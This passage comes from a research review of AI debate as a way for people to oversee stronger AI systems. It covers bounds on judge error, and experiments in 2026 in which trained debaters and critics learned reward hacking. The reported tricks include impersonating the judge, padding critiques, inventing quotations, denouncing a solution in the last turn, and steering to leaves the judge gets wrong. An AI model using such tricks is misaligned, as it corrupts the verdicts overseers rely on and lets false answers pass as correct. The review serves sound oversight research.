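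Collecting more judgments at the leaf is a better remedy for random error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models a judge whose answers vary, and uses repeated independent queries to estimate them. In Li and colleagues' protocol, only rejections need rechecking. If a judge errs 1% of the time, an honest Alice will face about 31 wrong rejections in 3,067 runs. Having three fresh judges review each one takes about 90 more judgments, and the chance that a majority upholds any of them is under 1%. Rechecking rejections hardly changes the chance of catching a false answer.

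Fresh judges would repeat a systematic error, but the harm it does depends partly on who picks the path. If Bob can steer to one leaf that the judge always gets wrong, an honest Alice loses every run. Bob's role requires no knowledge of the subject, so a program could make the random draws instead. In the five-level vote with 66 favourable answers at each step, any particular leaf would then come up about once in 1.25 billion runs.

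Random draws protect an honest Alice from a rare blind spot in the judge, but a dishonest Alice can still exploit it. In the five-level vote, a false conclusion requires at least 1.4 million false leaves, and she is completely safe only if the judge would accept all of them. But she could instead split each claim into four parts that must all be true. This also satisfies the limit of 4, and a false conclusion then needs only one false leaf, which she can place where the judge always errs.

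Mistakes by the judge can also multiply during training. For any constant c greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn with c mistakes if every verdict is right. On the same problems, k wrong verdicts lead to at least on the order of c × k mistakes. A learner that is shown the answers themselves, with k of them corrupted, can bring its long-run error rate down to the rate of corruption. Debaters see only verdicts on their own arguments, so one wrong verdict can mislead them about many later questions. These are worst-case constructions, and mistakes may multiply less in typical training.

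### Ways past the barrier

Li and colleagues suggest two ways to do better. One is to use Bob's knowledge, since the new protocol has him choose at random even though he can solve the same problems as Alice. Bob might also be able to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Nobody has yet turned either idea into a protocol that avoids the bound.

The other is to know something about the judge beyond its answers. *How to Avoid Debate* shows how much this can help when the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to two polynomials, one encoding all the questions in the computation and one encoding her answers, and proves that these answers lead to her conclusion. The overseer picks a random point and asks the judge one question there. If any of Alice's answers is wrong, her answer polynomial differs from the true one. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at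 very few points, so one question almost certainly exposes her. The method relies on cryptography that Alice can't break.

Unlike a database, a person can't be extended into such a polynomial. The random point usually corresponds to no meaningful question, and Li and colleagues think that applying similar methods to human judgment would require reading the code that implements that judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the polynomial case as a first step towards judges that a simple machine learning model could imitate. Even then, the guarantee would be about the model's answers, including any that differ from what people would say.

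If a computation is robust, the overseer doesn't need an honest Bob. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the overseer repeatedly restores a single AI to a saved state and questions it, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. As in *How to Avoid Debate*, the number of judgments depends on how large a share of wrong answers the result can withstand. In a test with robust circuits of up to 67 million judge queries, the overseer made a median of about 76 judgments. The five-level vote is much less robust, because errors in one leaf out of 6,700 can overturn it, so the number of judgments still grows exponentially with depth. Rewinding also requires the AI to carry out the whole computation, whereas in debate Alice builds only the path that Bob picks.

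Some sensitive arguments could be checked without human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and using debate for less precise ones. A program would then check a 1,000-step proof as a single leaf, however sensitive the proof is to errors in its steps. For arguments in ordinary language, UK AISI lists as an open problem whether some counterpart of error correction could turn a sensitive argument into a stable one. Von Neumann's method needed components that fail independently, but UK AISI warns that human judges' biases are strongly correlated between people and over time.

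## What experiments with trained debaters show

The theorems about debate describe debaters who play well, but training produces debaters who do whatever earned them reward. Researchers have trained language models in several debate games, most of them in 2026. In nearly all of these games, one model proposes a complete solution, another criticises it, and a judge reads everything and gives a verdict. An extra round lets a debater reply, but the judge still has to assess the whole solution, whereas an extra level in a decomposition tree would move the debate to a smaller question. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how errors grow with depth, but they are better evidence about how quickly debaters find a judge's weaknesses during training.

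### A test of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models, and their debaters split claims into subclaims. The task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator were trained separately, both starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. More capable models (GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) judged the leaves by majority vote over several checks.

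Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In each one, the researchers adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They measured its progress with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth (0 or 1). Lower is better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. Every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for decompositions that led to correct answers.

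Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a debate printed in the paper, from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

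Guan and Hou's explanation is that the theory identifies good strategies but doesn't show that gradient-based training can find them. They also think the failures reinforced each other, because incoherent subclaims made the judge's answers noisy, the noise kept the estimator from learning, and the poor estimator gave the prover no clear signal to learn from.

The researchers call the failure structural and not merely a matter of scale, but the experiment can't establish that. The smallest prover had about 20 updates and could not write coherent subclaims at the start, and the researchers list model size and computing power among the likely causes. They report exploiting the estimator as one of the degenerate strategies, but a prover that hardly changed can't have learned much exploitation. The trees were shallow, and the researchers did not compare different depths or measure obfuscation.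 The result is a warning that the protocol is hard to train, and it leaves open whether the protocol works once the debaters are competent.

### Training with and without an opponent

Google DeepMind tested a simpler game with much more capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67% of the test problems itself.

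In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, Bob adds a critique before the judge votes, and his reward is the remaining share. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions. The correct answers were used only to measure accuracy and to train one other model for comparison.

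Without an opponent, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With an opponent, her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers, but that gain is only two percentage points. The paper's estimate of a 99.9% probability that debate is better is too high, because it counts several attempts at the same problem as independent. The decline after the peak matters more than the gain, because people who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

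The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also stayed stable for much longer in debate than in the baseline, where it fell steadily. When baseline training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 60% almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Training exposed this systematic error without anyone looking for it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick like this carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, since the judge has the same weakness on every problem.

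The researchers also had Alice write her solution in short, numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Short steps alone did not protect the judge, though the experiment did not test recursive oversight, because one judge still read the entire solution.

### Critics that fool the judge

Bob can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy collapsed in those runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle flaw. He still used bold type and capitals, and late in training he rarely conceded, even when he was instructed to confirm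 correct solutions.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic, Bob, may lie, because they would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They want him to attack that answer as hard as a motivated lawyer would. They worry that much of what he learned was bluster, and that the limits needed to contain it may also suppress good objections.

A separate test suggests that Bob could not always convince the judge of the truth, which is a problem of completeness for debate. He learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him directly for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its feedback was too noisy.

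Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent project, from July 2026, that trained Qwen3-30B-A3B models on an easier set of mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy also rose in that project, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. In a version with four turns, the weaker of the two judges, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected more and more correct solutions as training went on. The critic had learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single random seed.

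Proposals can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse because training compares several attempts at the same problem. For example, a judge might at first accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, only 20% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 75% to 57.5%. Correct solutions still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, so training still favours them. But someone who used this judge to approve code changes would reject 80% of the correct ones.

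### Whether more rounds help the judge

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from Alice helped when the judge was weak, but preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit. They weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with a critique and a rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no opponent. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly matched its level with the normal judge and a critique alone.

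In debates before the weak judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after the rebuttal than before it.

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without changing any model's weights. Its method, best-of-N, generates N candidate solutions and keeps the one the judge approves most readily. Increasing N imitates stronger training. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, over 52,000 texts in all. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which had to answer with a single word.

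The 28 questions came from three benchmarks, and the effect of extra rounds differed between them:

- On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate and lowered their accuracy. A critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further.
- On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, selection by the judge alone already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A rebuttal raised it further.
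- On proofs in Lean, a critique reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy again.

On the first two benchmarks, debate also beat a proposer with a larger thinking budget, so longer transcripts did not explain the gains. On the Lean proofs, the larger budget helped more than debate did. Arcadia Alignment concludes that where judge hacking occurs, deeper debates resist it better, but its debates had at most three turns.

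*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found almost no benefit from rebuttals. The debaters had no debate training, and the critic could agree with the proposer if it thought the answer was right. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics to the original tests on programming and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score.

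| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | One critique | With rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
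| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four rows and lowered it in the other four. One critique made a large difference in some rows and almost none in others. These debaters were not under pressure to fool the judge, which may be why rebuttals had less to correct than in the other two studies.

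More turns lowered accuracy in a toy experiment from August 2026, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*. It repeats Irving and colleagues' early image debates with a judge that sees four of an image's 36 cells. The players were exact search programs, and the judge learned from the games it judged. In one version with handwritten digits, the first player named the right digit 93.4% of the time with two turns and 88.9% with four, compared with 94.4% without an opponent.

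The post gives no clear explanation for the drop. The search budget may have contributed, since a limit of 1,296 evaluations per image allows 36 options per turn in a two-turn game but only six in a four-turn game. The judge also saw four cells regardless of the number of turns, so extra turns added no evidence.

In this experiment, an opponent helped when the judge could not adapt. As the search grew stronger, the accuracy of a player without an opponent fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of images. With an opponent, it stayed close to its starting level. The post's interpretation is that the opponent mainly kept the player away from rare evidence that fools the judge. The benefit of debate in DeepMind's training runs, where the judge was also fixed, could have the same explanation.

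### Which judges benefit from a critique

Elasky and colleagues attribute the differences between their judges to two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Three of the original five pairings met both conditions, and in those, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over a proposer who argued unopposed, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings met neither condition and gained nothing.

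In a sample of its correct verdicts on programming problems, the gpt-oss-20B judge had done its own verification 67–82% of the time when there was no critic. This fell to 16–31% with a critic, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

The update describes this as a minimum level of ability below which debate stops helping. The judge seems to need the ability to follow up a specific objection, such as an input on which a program fails, though this is a hypothesis based on few pairings. The ability to solve the problems can't be what sets the limit, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and benefited greatly, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit. The update also counts gpt-oss on mathematics as a success because debate beat a proposer who argued at length, but in the table the judge did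 just as well when it read only the answer.

Even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. On programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. The problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was often simply endorsing the critic's view. That works when the critic is free to agree, but it would fail with a critic like DeepMind's Bob, which learned to attack nearly everything.

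### Whether the critic has to be trained

The original debate proposal trains both sides against each other, on the theory that a better critic forces the proposer to be more accurate. An early experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), supported the value of this self-play. Its judge could read only the quotations that the debaters chose from a short story, so skilled debaters could help the judge just by quoting the right passage.

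In Arcadia Alignment's tests, where the judge could see the whole problem, using best-of-N to select critiques as well as solutions made no significant difference. A critic with suitable instructions did about as well. But the uncertainty was large, and best-of-N only chooses among outputs the model already produces, so it can't discover a new strategy the way thousands of training steps might.

Results from actual training suggest the opposite. Kenton and colleagues report that early runs with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline without an opponent. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026), which trains a generator and a critic to improve factual writing and code, also found that a critic that keeps learning is more effective than a fixed one. That method verifies part of the output, so its critic has less to gain from bluffing. A fixed critic may be adequate until the proposer learns to get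 past it, which would reconcile the findings.

Selecting critiques by the judge's score can also favour ones that are persuasive but wrong. One faulty program in Arcadia Alignment's set is meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The winning critique tested it on a star with a centre and two outer points. The program's formula gives 6, the critique claimed the correct answer was 4, and the judge rejected the program with near certainty.

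The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one tip. Each two-move trip from there through the centre has an even chance of reaching the other tip, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The critique's counterexample was real and the verdict was correct, but the judge accepted a false calculation. A weaker critique used the same case but got 6 and missed the bug.

### Deeper recursion and hidden flaws

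*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) is the closest experiment to a test of recursion depth, though it involves no debate, judge or training. It examines language models that call themselves to work on parts of a long text. Going from one level of calls to two lowered accuracy and greatly increased running time. DeepSeek v3.2 spent over 12 minutes on one question, much of it on repeated verification. In a retrieval task, the deeper calls made the model produce well-known mathematical and physical constants from memory instead of searching the text.

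The bounds for decomposition trees assume that leaf error and combination error stay the same as the tree gets deeper. If models do worse on subtasks when there are more levels, as they did here, errors will grow faster than a bound based on error rates from shallow trees predicts.

None of these experiments included a planted obfuscated argument, and in most of them it would be hard to construct one, because a critic can usually recompute a solution to a competition problem or try a program on small inputs. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments problem does not directly apply to their protocol. In DeepMind's game, the judge rules on the final answer, so even if a critic finds the flawed step, the judge may still have to work out the correct answer alone.

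The critic's response to a second faulty program in Arcadia Alignment's tests comes closest to the position of the honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. The program uses a search method that can miss the cheapest option, and the critic correctly said so. The critic then built an input meant to make the program fail, worked through it, and found that the program gave the right result. It could only claim that some larger input would expose the flaw. The comparison is imperfect because this critic had instructions to attack every program, so its confidence didn't show that it knew the program was wrong.

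Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler subclaims. Guan and Hou propose tests with deep trees, hidden flaws and branches that take very different amounts of work to check. They would run these tests only after the judge's answers are reliable, the subclaims are coherent and the estimator has learned to give accurate probabilities, none of which their own experiment achieved.
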